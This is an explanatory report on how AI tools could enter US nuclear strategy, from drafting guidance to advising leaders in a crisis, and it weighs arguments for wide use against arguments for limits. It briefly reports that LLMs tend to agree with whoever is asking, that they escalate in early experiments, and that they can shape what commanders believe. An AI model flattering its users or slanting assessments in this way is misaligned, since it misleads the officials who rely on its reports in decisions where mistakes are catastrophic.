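# AI tools in nuclear strategy work, from drafting policy memos to advising leaders in a crisis

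## How nuclear decisions are prepared and where AI tools could enter

Nuclear strategy is a state's planning for what its nuclear weapons should deter, when its leaders might use them, and against which targets. Most of it is office work in which officials write guidance, analysts summarise intelligence, planners turn broad aims into lists of targets, and advisers brief leaders. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do parts of all these jobs. Defence ministries already use them for everyday paperwork, and the Pentagon runs a chatbot platform for its own staff.

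Most governments say they will not let a machine order a launch. The US version of this pledge, which the Trump administration repeated in May 2026, promises a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions, as the Arms Control Association notes in *Engaging the Younger Generations*. This still leaves AI a lot of room, because software can choose which reports a person reads, word the memo and narrow the options before that person makes the final decision. Following a nuclear decision from the beginning helps show how much room there is, and the United States is the best-documented case.

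### One person decides, many people prepare

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, a power called sole authority. Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025) traces it to 1948, when the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior security officials, adopted a paper that left the decision to "the Chief Executive". The president can ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement. Neither the generals nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

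One person decides, but that person works from material other people have written, and how they write it can affect the decision. Harry Truman learned about the atomic bomb in April 1945, less than two weeks into his presidency, partly from a memo by Leslie Groves, the general who ran the bomb project. In the opening sentence, Groves took for granted that the bomb would help win the war, and further on he wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Groves presented the matter as settled, though nobody had lied to Truman or taken away any of his authority. Knight-Boyle reads the memo as support for historians who think Truman inherited the decision to bomb Hiroshima more than he made it.

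### From presidential guidance to the black book

The options a president sees today come out of a chain of documents that takes years to work through. Knight-Boyle reconstructed it partly from interviews with Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command (STRATCOM, the military command responsible for nuclear operations), and Greg Weaver, a former nuclear policy official on the Joint Staff. It runs roughly like this:

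1. The White House issues employment guidance, or keeps the previous president's. A working group from the Pentagon, the Joint Staff and the State and Energy departments usually drafts it. Kehler sums up its content as "If deterrence fails, I want you to do the following things."
2. The secretary of defense turns the president's aims into more detailed guidance, which ranks the plans by priority and sets out the forces available for them.
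3. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, turns that into instructions for the commanders who write the plans.
4. Military planners choose targets, match a weapon to each one by yield, range and accuracy, and write the operational plans. Lawyers check the work against the law of armed conflict as it goes along.
5. The chairman and the secretary take part in approving the finished options and briefing them to the president. The options then go into the "black book", a binder that stays near the president at all times.

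Planners keep revising the strike options. If Russia dismantles some missile silos, they remove those silos from the option that covered them, and if it builds new ones, they may add those. After Jimmy Carter complained that the binder was too dense to use in a hurry, a simpler set of options replaced it, which a former military aide to Bill Clinton likened to a Denny's breakfast menu. The change was sensible, but it required someone to decide what a president could do without.

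The Pentagon is reviewing its nuclear guidance again. In August 2026 its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, described a "relook at the employment guidance", and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM, spoke of "expanding options" for the president (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say*, 2026). Both stressed limited, regional options. The review will feed into an update of the president's guidance, and the administration must give Congress a summary 60 days before the changes take effect (Liang, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, 2026). The Pentagon last updated its guidance in 2024, after a formal posture review in 2022 (Arms Control Association, *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, 2026). These updates involve months of drafting and redrafting among several departments, which is the sort of work LLMs are good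 at.

### Ten minutes, or several weeks

The best-known nuclear scenario is a surprise missile attack. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the launch almost at once. Officers at STRATCOM and at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, judge how confident they are that the attack is real, and a conference call adds increasingly senior officials until it reaches the president. Ground radars can confirm the missiles in flight about ten minutes after launch. The system compares two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics so that a fault in one should not make both indicate an attack.

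A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Analysts estimate that detection, assessment and sending out the order would leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. A president who felt rushed could order a launch before radars had confirmed an attack. Land-based missiles can leave their silos two minutes after crews receive the order, and nobody can recall them.

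Instead of picking from the black book, the president can wait, since submarines at sea would probably survive an attack. The president can also ask STRATCOM to develop a new option, which the military calls adaptive planning. According to Knight-Boyle's interviewees, planners can put together a small strike fairly quickly, with a faster legal review, but could not design a strike with hundreds of weapons for entirely new objectives during a crisis.

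A surprise attack, the scenario that gets most of the attention, may not be the most likely way for a president to face the question of using nuclear weapons. Kehler thinks a president would most plausibly raise it during a crisis or regional war with a nuclear-armed adversary, perhaps after the conflict had grown beyond what anybody expected. Colby also said he feared a local war with local nuclear use more than a mass attack on the United States. In such a case there may be no missile in the air. Officers can ask the president questions and call in more advisers, and leaders may have days or weeks, as Shanahan points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). The extra time makes a large difference to what AI could safely do, because a staff can check a machine's summary against the original reports in three days but not in eight minutes.

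### The five functions of nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the name for the people, procedures and systems that warn of an attack, carry information to leaders and carry their orders to the forces. It comprises some 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, by an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Its designers work to an "always/never" rule: the weapons must always fire when the president orders it and never otherwise. The Pentagon divides the work into five functions, which Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, define along these lines:

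- Force management: assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the nuclear forces.
- Planning: writing and revising plans for the use of nuclear weapons and other forces.
- Situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information about friendly and hostile forces and about events that could matter.
- Decision-making: the assessment, review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons.
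- Force direction: carrying out the decision, including orders to stop or to disable weapons, and preventing any use without authority.

Cortino and Murphy warn that these functions would blur together in a crisis. An assessment of what the enemy is doing (monitoring) would prompt a request for a new option (planning) while the president was already on the line (decision-making). The output of an AI tool that officials approved for one function could therefore be used in another within minutes.

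### Older automation and newer AI

Computers have been part of nuclear warning almost from the start. In the 1950s, the SAGE air defence network used large computers to process radar data and guide interceptors. The early missile-warning radars that followed filtered clutter from their own returns, and by the 1970s satellites could automatically distinguish a missile's heat from the background. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) reviews this history and concludes that today's AI is fundamentally different.

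Much of the older automation follows fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same output and an engineer can trace how the machine arrived at it. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems of this kind. The military also uses narrow AI, which learns one task from data, such as recognising objects in satellite images. NORAD's Pathfinder tool, for example, combines data from more than 300 sensors into a single picture. Narrow AI can be wrong and can be hard to explain, but engineers can test it on its one task.

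An LLM learns from vast amounts of text and produces text in answer to any request, so the same model can shorten a cable, translate a speech and argue for a nuclear strike. Its answer may change with the wording of the question, or from one attempt to the next, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, judged in September 2025 that even the best LLMs were "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have become far more capable since then, but they are still opaque.

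A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or summarises information and options for a person who decides. The term covers any technology that does this job, from a simple map display to a chatbot. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps without a person directing each one. If an official asks a plain LLM about a new missile deployment, it answers from its training and any documents the official has supplied. An agent might search several databases, compare satellite images and run a calculation before writing its answer. That answer is better researched, but it depends on many small choices that no person has reviewed.

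Experts disagree about whether AI is already part of NC3. Participants in a February 2026 roundtable assumed that it is, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Shanahan had found no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. Most of the disagreement is probably about what counts as "AI". Narrow tools have been in and around these systems for years, but there is no comparable public record for LLMs and agents. Hays notes that the United States has not explicitly decided to put AI into the points in NC3 where the critical decisions happen.

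### Five uses, from the desk to the crisis room

AI that informs people rather than controls weapons could enter nuclear strategy through five kinds of work. They are easiest to understand in order of how close each is to the decision.

Drafting and editing is the use of AI furthest from the nuclear decision itself. An official asks an LLM to tighten a memo, reconcile comments from four departments or suggest wording for declaratory policy, which is what a state says publicly about when it would use nuclear weapons. Several people will normally read the result before it is sent on. They will catch a wrong date, but they may not notice that "would consider" has become "would", or that the option the author liked least now gets only half a sentence.

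Research and intelligence summaries come next. An LLM can process more text than any analyst could and select what seems important, but this selection also leaves things out. Shanahan worries that somebody outside the nuclear system could use an LLM for an ordinary assessment, which then feeds into a broader one and eventually informs a nuclear plan without anybody at the top knowing that AI was involved. He wants leaders to insist on disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options.

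In war planning, US analysts already use machine-learning tools for the initial processing of satellite images, which underlie much military targeting. Austin Long, a nuclear policy scholar at MIT who wrote a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, considers planning one of the less risky uses of AI. He thinks such tools may even prevent mistakes like the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. AI could also help with bomber routes and adaptive planning, or play the adversary in a wargame, a simulated conflict in which the players' choices shape what happens next. But Long cautions that if planners can produce new options much faster, the people who have to choose among them may not keep up.

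Warning and assessment means judging whether an attack is under way and, if so, what kind. AI could combine infrared and radar data with records of past launches and intelligence on the adversary's readiness. Long considers the added risk of a false alarm modest because the process is already half automated. Hays thinks clearer data could allow time for a longer conference among more people, but reports that other experts fear miscalculation.

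Advice to leaders in a crisis is the use closest to the decision itself. Long's paper breaks the change into small steps. The first moves the pages of the paper black book onto a tablet. The second adds three-dimensional displays, and the third adds links to other databases. In the fourth, the software offers information that the president seems to be looking for but has not managed to ask for. In the fifth, it recommends courses of action, with arguments for and against. Long finds each step potentially reasonable but thinks each one probably adds risk. The fourth step seems to be the biggest, because the software goes from fetching what a person has asked to see to guessing what the person ought to see.

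Side by side, the five uses compare roughly as follows:

| Use | Time available | Ease of checking the output | What an error could lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and editing | Days to months | Easy for facts; harder for changes of tone or emphasis | Guidance or a public statement that commits a state to more, or less, than its leaders meant |
| Research and intelligence summaries | Hours to weeks | Moderate: readers must go back to the sources, and omissions leave no trace | A wrong picture of an adversary that later work takes as given |
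| War planning and wargames | Months or years for standing plans; far less in a crisis | Good for routes and target data; poor for predictions of how an adversary would react | A flawed option in the black book, or false confidence that a limited strike would stay limited |
| Warning and assessment | Minutes | Poor, except by comparison with independent sensors | A false alarm that leads to a launch, or a real attack that officers dismiss |
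| Advice to leaders in a crisis | Under ten minutes to several weeks | Poor under attack, better in a slow crisis; often no known right answer | A nuclear strike, or a missed chance to avoid one |

Checking generally gets harder towards the bottom of the table, but tasks far from the decision are not necessarily safe. A mistake in a research summary can go unnoticed for years and then appear in the president's briefing during a crisis, whereas a false alarm can be checked against a second set of sensors.

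The Federation of American Scientists roundtable divided the field differently. Its participants, more than 60 people from government, industry and research, listed eight ways in which AI could enter nuclear systems. Five carry the names of the command functions. The other three are research and development (simulating warheads, for example), communications, and diagnostics and maintenance. Three of the eight match the uses above fairly well:

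- Situation monitoring covers warning and assessment, along with much of the intelligence work.
- Planning covers war planning, including the drafting of operational plans.
- Decision-making covers advice to leaders.

The remaining categories mostly concern weapons, equipment and the transmission of orders. The most extreme form of force direction is automated launch, which governments say they rule out. Participants thought research and development might be among the less risky areas but saw extreme risk in decision support.

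The list has no category for ordinary memo-writing and policy research, understandably, since this work happens in offices that are not part of any nuclear system. But LLMs are spreading fastest in those offices. The Federation of American Scientists does warn about function creep, the gradual spread of a tool from its approved task into more sensitive ones without a new review. A chatbot that staff have used for memos all year is an obvious candidate for this when a crisis begins and time is short.

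People on both sides of the debate mostly agree that a human should make the final decision, but they disagree about whether that is enough. Supporters of wide use expect better-informed staff and leaders to make fewer mistakes. Advocates of limits think that AI that selects the facts and words the options has already shaped the decision, and that a leader in a hurry is unlikely to notice.

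## The case for using AI widely in support of human decisions

The officers who run US nuclear forces have publicly called for more AI in their work. In August 2026 Admiral Correll, the head of STRATCOM, told DoDIIS, the Defense Intelligence Agency's conference on information systems, that AI could flag signs of change long before a human analyst would, giving intelligence agencies more time to warn leaders, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He also wanted decision-support tools and wargaming systems that could model missions quickly for senior leaders. He said the United States was "not where we need to be yet" because new programmes often fail to mature and agencies don't share their data.

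Correll's predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, made much the same argument at the same conference two years earlier. In his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, Cotton said that STRATCOM was developing "human-led" decision-support tools to help leaders respond to complex situations when time is short. AI would process vast amounts of data and inform people faster, but people would still make the decisions. Correll has since summarized this in a slogan about turning data advantage into decision advantage and then into warfighting advantage, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported early in his tenure in *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*.

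Supporters of wide use make four separate claims: that people cannot read all the data, that a staff with AI can examine more options in the same time, that a tool can challenge a group's assumptions, and that a rival who adopts AI first gains an advantage. A reader can accept one of these and reject the others, because they depend on different facts and support different uses.

### More data than people can read

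STRATCOM has more kinds of weapons to watch for than it used to. Correll listed cruise missiles, hypersonic gliders and weapons that travel through orbit among the systems other countries are developing. A traditional ballistic missile follows a predictable arc after its engines burn out, but a glider can turn, so officers need to combine data from more sensors to follow it. Correll wants to bring together space-based sensors and intelligence sources to do this. Cotton complained that his staff still entered too much data by hand.

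This argument supports using AI in research and intelligence summaries, and also in warning. In research, the fair comparison is with real analysts, who have more reports than they can read and also leave things out. Supporters therefore need to show only that an LLM misses less than a busy analyst does, or that it misses different things, so that the two together catch more.

Supporters of using AI in warning systems mostly hope it will give leaders more time to decide. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that AI could greatly reduce the risk of accidental escalation if it did so, although experts dispute whether it would. Benjamin Zala of Monash University wants to limit how states use AI-assisted warning data, but he sees another possible benefit. He argues that better detection of anomalies could make a state more confident that its nuclear forces would survive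 a first strike. That confidence would give it less reason to fire in a hurry. His brief appears in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), a collection of policy recommendations on AI and the decision to go to war.

All of this depends on the data being available and correct. Cotton acknowledged that STRATCOM did not yet have such data. Its data came in incompatible formats, new systems took a long time to get permission to operate, and he worried about leaders receiving contradictory information. Correll is concerned that an adversary will tamper with the data. He expects opponents to try to "delay or distort our decision-making", according to Breaking Defense's *No such thing as a regional conflict anymore, STRATCOM chief says* (2026). An LLM that fails to detect a planted report could quickly repeat it in many summaries. The case for wide use therefore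 also depends on readers being able to trace a summary back to its sources and having time to do so.

### More options in the same time

The most concrete examples so far come from logistics. General Randall Reed heads Transportation Command, which moves US forces worldwide, including those STRATCOM needs in place for its own missions. In a joint interview with Correll in June 2026, he said that AI lets his staff produce options for Correll "faster and sooner", according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026). For example, the software predicts weather and sea conditions so planners can see where to speed up a movement or choose another route. Planners can soon check such predictions against whether the ship arrives on time.

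Robert Peters, who leads a national security centre at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, wants to go considerably further. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he argues that nuclear strategy is basically about anticipating how an adversary will respond in extreme and mostly unprecedented situations. He thinks the Pentagon should use AI, including LLMs, to help with this. In a war with China, for example, planners might want to hit important targets with conventional weapons but fear that too many strikes would provoke a nuclear response.

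Peters would give the software a model of how China makes decisions, profiles of individual leaders, China's assumed objectives, the current position of each side's forces, and an estimate of how much each side thinks is at stake. Planners would then ask what China might do if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. He makes up some figures to show what an answer could look like:

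- 68%: large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan
- 20%: no response
- 10%: a nuclear strike that destroys the US base in Guam
- 2%: a nuclear strike on Hawaii

The last two add up to a 12% chance of nuclear use. Even a rough figure like this could be useful. Two officers may agree that a nuclear reply is "unlikely" when one means 1% and the other 20%, and they may not discover the disagreement until they have to give a number.

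In his second example, China has already used a nuclear weapon, and the president orders a nuclear strike on Chinese forces, meant to end the war without widening it. The commander runs several strike options through the model. It calculates which is most likely to end the conflict and which carries the greatest risk of a full-scale nuclear response.

These examples support using AI in war planning and, once a war is under way, in advising leaders. Some of the benefit would come from speed alone, since faster tools might let planners design a very large new strike during a crisis, which they cannot do now. But speed helps only if the delay comes from producing options, and Long cautioned that it might come from choosing among them. A president with eight minutes to decide is probably no better off with twelve options than with three. Staff could still improve those three by examining forty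 options in advance and rejecting the bad ones.

Peters acknowledges that his case also depends on good predictions. He writes that if AI models can predict an adversary's reactions better than humans can, it is "irresponsible not to use them". No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so nobody can check how often a 10% forecast of nuclear use comes true. Human experts have the same problem, and Peters only needs the model to do better than they do. But much of what he would feed into it is human judgement. If analysts underestimate how much Hainan matters to Beijing, all four percentages could be wrong, despite being given to decimal places.

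### The adversary's point of view

In a crisis, leaders can easily mistake an adversary's defensive moves for preparations to attack, and they tend to overlook how threatening their own precautions look to the other side. Scholars of international relations call the underlying problem the security dilemma. What one state does to protect itself frightens another, which responds in a way that frightens the first.

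Marcus Holmes of William & Mary and Nicholas Wheeler of the University of Birmingham think AI could help leaders notice when this is happening, a skill they call "security dilemma sensibility". Leaders have it if they are open to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear and recognise that their own actions may have contributed to that fear. In their brief for Erskine's collection, Holmes and Wheeler argue that AI could search large amounts of historical and current data for patterns that human analysts overlook. This could help leaders correct a misreading of the adversary and choose a response that takes its fears into account.

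They develop the idea through thought experiments about the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that rehearsed the move to nuclear war. By many accounts, some Soviet officials feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. These thought experiments can show where AI advice would fit into a decision, but not that a model would have given the right advice or that anybody would have listened.

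Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* summarises an article in which Holmes and Wheeler accept that AI cannot feel fear or trust, but see value in the unemotional perspective it can offer people under great strain. AI could still help people recognise an adversary's fear. Suppose an adversary moves its mobile missile launchers out of their bases. A staff officer could ask an LLM for several explanations, including one in which the adversary expects to be attacked, and for a list of US moves over the past week that might have led it to expect this. The officers would still have to judge which explanation was right.

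RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* centres on a similar hope, that AI's most important effect on nuclear strategy will be to help people think differently about escalation, risk and bargaining. This claim supports a wider range of uses than the other three. An analyst could ask AI for the strongest objection to an assessment, and a wargame could include an AI adversary that doesn't behave as the US players expect. The claim even supports using AI in drafting, since an official could ask how a sentence of declaratory policy might sound in Beijing before publication. In a slow crisis, a leader's advisers could do the same with a message to the other side.

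But the tool would have to add something the group doesn't already believe. An LLM that works mainly from an agency's own assessments may restate the agency's assumptions in better prose, and LLMs also tend to agree with whoever is asking. Leaders would also have to want their views challenged. A president who has stopped listening to the Russia experts may not listen to software either, although an official might find it easier to ask a machine for an unpopular interpretation than to defend one in a meeting.

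The more sympathetic reading, that the adversary is acting out of fear, also has to be right reasonably often. Sometimes an adversary moves its missiles because it plans to use them, and a leader who mistook this for fear could lose valuable time. Holmes and Wheeler want leaders only to consider that an adversary may be afraid, not to assume it.

### The fear of falling behind

Correll told the DoDIIS audience that the first nation to fully and responsibly harness AI would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage". Cotton had said in 2024 that the United States was ahead of its adversaries and had to expand its lead. He also thought that technological superiority itself deters adversaries by making them less certain of their calculations. Correll warned that adversaries could use advanced AI for cyber operations, disinformation and targeting in ways that shorten the time for decisions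 and make escalation more likely.

This argument is less specific to nuclear strategy than it sounds. Correll listed sensing, analysis, planning, logistics, and command and control as the areas where AI would bring the advantage, and most of these matter at least as much in conventional war. Of the five uses, the argument best fits warning and war planning, because a side that sees or plans faster than its opponent may benefit. For the same reason, it gives some support to using AI for intelligence work and advice in a crisis. It gives little support to using AI for memos, because a rival would probably gain little by editing them faster.

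The size of the advantage is also uncertain. A faster staff might well win a conventional battle, but a country whose submarines would survive an attack can retaliate even if its staff is slow. The claim holds in nuclear strategy only if being first leads to better decisions that a rival can't soon match. A state that rushed a faulty warning tool into service would gain no advantage, and its rival would have no good reason to copy it. Supporters also have to assume that the competition itself won't make both sides less safe. Luba Zatsepina of Liverpool John Moores University, another contributor to Erskine's collection, expects the competition to become an arms race that makes decisions about nuclear use less predictable.

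STRATCOM's commanders advocate caution in some areas. Correll told DefenseScoop that AI was helping his staff "accelerate decision loops" beyond the pace of US adversaries, but that STRATCOM would be "very deliberate" about the technology it used for its nuclear capabilities. Cotton wanted research on unexpected behaviour, on how errors could cascade from one AI model to another, and on how AI could enter nuclear decisions indirectly. That research takes time, and a commander who believes in an existential race will find it harder to wait for the results.

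### What the supporters rule out

All of these supporters want people to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the film *WarGames*, a computer called WOPR controls the US arsenal and nearly starts a war. Cotton said in November 2024 that STRATCOM has no WOPR and never would, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss*. In Senate testimony the following year, quoted by Peters, he promised that AI would stay "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". Correll has also promised to keep a human in the loop and has said that AI will not replace people for key decisions.

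Peters doesn't want AI to have the authority to make launch decisions or to determine military courses of action or sets of targets. He also thinks that greatly speeding up nuclear decisions would probably do more harm than good. Holmes and Wheeler argue that if leaders relied too heavily on AI, data could crowd out the personal contact through which adversaries come to trust each other. They would use AI as one tool within a strategy of building trust and talking directly to the other side.

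None of them rules out AI advice to leaders in a crisis. Holmes and Wheeler wrote their argument for that situation, and Cotton wanted decision-support tools for leaders who are short of time. Peters's second example comes close to the last of Long's five steps, in which software recommends courses of action. The commander would use the model to identify the strike most likely to end the war, but the model wouldn't make the choice. Peters considers this acceptable because the commander would treat the model's answer as only one input.

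## The case for limits, and for keeping AI out of crisis advice

Critics of wide use doubt Peters's expectation that AI advice would remain only one input among several. Some accept AI in most nuclear-related work but want barriers to keep it from spreading into the sensitive parts. Others would keep generative AI, meaning LLMs and similar systems that produce text, images or simulations, away from anyone advising a leader in a crisis, at least until researchers understand it better. People often confuse these two positions, but a critic can support the first without the second.

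Both groups worry less about a computer launching missiles than about how AI-written material might influence the people who decide whether to launch them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) criticizes researchers and policymakers for fixating on AI-launched weapons and neglecting more realistic threats.

### Barriers around low-risk work

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable argued that the risk depends on the function AI serves, and they thought it unhelpful to sort people into "pro-AI" and "anti-AI". Anyone proposing a use should say which system would do the work and what the person would still do before judging the danger. If software wrongly predicts that a radar part is about to wear out, technicians replace a good part, but if it wrongly concludes from radar data that an attack is under way, there may be no time to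 correct the mistake.

The Federation therefore wants the government to start with uses such as maintenance, logistics, searching for cyber vulnerabilities and sorting satellite images. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) similarly finds opportunities in planning and predictive maintenance but puts avoiding catastrophe and preserving human judgement first.

Function creep could undo these limits. Suppose a command approves an LLM to summarise its logistics reports in January. By summer, officers who like it are using it to summarise intelligence reports too. A crisis begins in autumn, and someone asks it which of the adversary's moves matter most, then what the admiral's options are. The LLM is now advising on nuclear options, though nobody decided that it should, because each new use looked like a small extension of the last.

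A tool's good record on one task is also a poor guide to how it will perform on another. Several roundtable participants described AI models as "spiky", very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so a year of accurate logistics summaries is little evidence of how well a model would interpret a Chinese missile alert. The Federation proposes "firebreaks" between functions, so that a tool would need a new review, tests and authorisation before staff could use it for more sensitive work.

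The Federation gives no example of a tool that has crept into nuclear work like this, though secrecy would probably hide one. AI is spreading in related military work. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and used it to support intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran. Commanders chose to use it there, so this is ordinary adoption and not function creep. But it means more officers will enter a nuclear crisis with AI tools they already use every day.

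### When the human sees only AI-made assessments

Barriers between functions would not help much if AI had already shaped the information that crosses them. In September 2026, Isabelle Williams wrote *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit. Williams argues that a human in the loop is necessary but not sufficient. AI is already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support, so it could influence how leaders interpret a warning or judge an adversary's intentions. Williams finds it unclear what "meaningful human control" would mean if leaders relied on AI-made assessments, or if events moved so fast that they needed AI to keep up. Williams wants governments to include AI in their fail-safe reviews, which are independent checks for ways nuclear systems could fail.

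Presidents have always depended on other people's assessments, as Truman depended on Groves. But a president can ask an officer where a judgement came from, and two officers who disagree can argue in front of the president. If one AI model writes the warning assessment, the intelligence summary and the list of options, all three may agree because they contain the same mistake.

Invented figures show how much this could matter in missile warning, where officers compare data from infrared satellites and radars. Suppose each type of sensor wrongly indicates an attack in one of 1,000 difficult cases, and that their faults are unrelated. Both will be wrong together in one case in a million. Now suppose a single AI model interprets the data from both and wrongly reports an attack in one case in 10,000. The model is ten times more reliable than either sensor, but false alarms that appear to have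 support from both are about a hundred times more common. Williams's argument is therefore most convincing where AI stands between the leader and every source, and much weaker where officers have the access and time to check the original data.

Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, adds that AI may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat. Agahi illustrates the danger of poorly verified intelligence with the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The US military was using AI in that war to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets.

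This example doesn't show that AI makes such errors more likely. People made them long before LLMs, as in the Belgrade embassy bombing. Agahi also sees benefits in warning, where AI could help operators recognise a faulty sensor. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

### Shanahan's argument for precaution

Shanahan was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, as the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* notes. He wrote in 2025 that there may be no better case for applying the precautionary principle than AI in nuclear operations. The principle usually means that if a mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible, the people who want to introduce a technology must show that it is safe, and uncertainty is a reason to wait.

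In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) begins his argument with the number of systems involved. An error in one AI model can pass to a second system that uses its output and then to a third, and several models working together may behave in ways that nobody designed. No current simulation can reproduce the whole nuclear command system during a real crisis. Exercises and wargames help, but he considers them insufficient. Engineers usually find the remaining faults in a complex system by letting it fail and repairing it, which is not acceptable here because "for some failures, there may not be a second chance."

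In that speech he said developments in AI over the past year had made the risks worse. He expects the most serious risks to come from AI that speeds up decisions, acts on people's behalf and shapes "what commanders believe to be true", more than from AI with authority over weapons. He warned of "epistemic capture", which he considers more insidious than automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. He also worries about AI agents, because he thinks it is much harder to enforce what an agent must never do than to direct it towards a task.

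Shanahan expects AI to be very useful in areas such as warhead design and weapon safety, and he is not asking for a general halt. He wants leaders to study every system that could influence a nuclear decision, including conventional ones, and he accepts that the results might justify outright bans in some places.

Peters and Shanahan agree more than Peters suggests by quoting Shanahan as a prominent critic. In the judgement Peters quotes, Shanahan says the risks probably outweigh the benefits if AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces human involvement in launches. Peters doesn't want either of those things. They do disagree about LLMs. Peters would use them if they predicted an adversary's behaviour better than people do, while Shanahan thought in 2025 that they were unfit for nuclear intelligence analysis.

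Alvin Chew and Asha Hemrajani of RSIS, a Singapore research institute, make a blunter demand in *Will AI Enhance Decision-Making in the Use of Nuclear Weapons?* (2025). They want policymakers to refrain from using LLMs in real nuclear decisions until researchers know more about how the models behave. They point to early experiments in which LLMs tended to escalate. They also suspect, without offering evidence, that a person would find it easier to launch a weapon if AI had supported the decision. Their condition for lifting the restriction is hard to meet, because they ask for research under "real-world conflict conditions", which may not arise until an actual crisis.

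Waiting also has risks, because if AI could catch a faulty sensor, keeping it out leaves in place a danger that has already produced false alarms. Precaution is easier to defend for crisis advice, where nobody can show that a model's recommendation is right, than for equipment checks, where engineers can measure whether the software helps.

A ban on AI limited to the crisis room would also need the disclosure rule that Shanahan wants, because advisers could follow the ban and still give a briefing based on reports that LLMs had summarised a month earlier.

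### Synthetic foresight

The most detailed theory of how AI advice could make a crisis worse is in *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (*European Journal of International Security*, 2026), by James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen. The article is partly a reply to Holmes and Wheeler, who hope AI will help leaders consider more interpretations of what an adversary is doing. Johnson fears that in a real crisis AI would leave leaders with fewer.

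Johnson begins by distinguishing forecasting from foresight. A forecast uses data to estimate how likely an event is in the near future. Foresight is closer to disciplined imagination, in which planners invent several possible futures, without claiming that any will happen, so that fewer events surprise them. Generative AI can do both at once by imagining a war, attaching a percentage to it and showing it on a map. Johnson calls this "synthetic foresight", and he mainly fears that people will mistake an invented story for a measurement. Older research on crises mostly blames miscalculation on ambiguous or missing information. Johnson expects leaders to also face too many AI-generated scenarios.

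He describes three mechanisms. In the first, catastrophic scenarios become normal to think about. For example, a model might frequently produce a Chinese nuclear response to US naval activity in the Taiwan Strait. Each run is only an exercise, but after a hundred of them the outcome feels familiar. Someone includes it in a contingency plan, and the next group of planners takes it as an assumption.

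This would reverse an old habit among intelligence analysts, who have avoided predicting rare disasters because such predictions are usually wrong and analysts, unlike models, have reputations to lose. Johnson also suspects that LLMs have learned a skewed picture of crises, because scholars write much more about escalation than about crises that did not escalate.

In the second mechanism, AI makes ambiguous acts look like evidence of hostile intent. A convoy leaving a missile base could be part of an exercise, a warning or preparation for an attack. A human analyst might list all three, but a system that labels the convoy "escalatory, high confidence" hides the uncertainty from the leader. Johnson's example is Iran's retaliation against a US base in Qatar in 2025. Iran planned the strike to avoid casualties, and human analysts understood this as restraint. Johnson thinks generative AI might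 have classified the strike simply as aggression.

In the third mechanism, each side reacts to AI-generated scenarios in ways that make them more likely to come true. One state raises its alert level because its AI system predicts an attack. The other state sees the alert but not the prediction behind it, so it takes precautions of its own. The first state's system then treats these precautions as further evidence of an attack. Both sides now have more reason to fear a war, even if neither wanted one at first.

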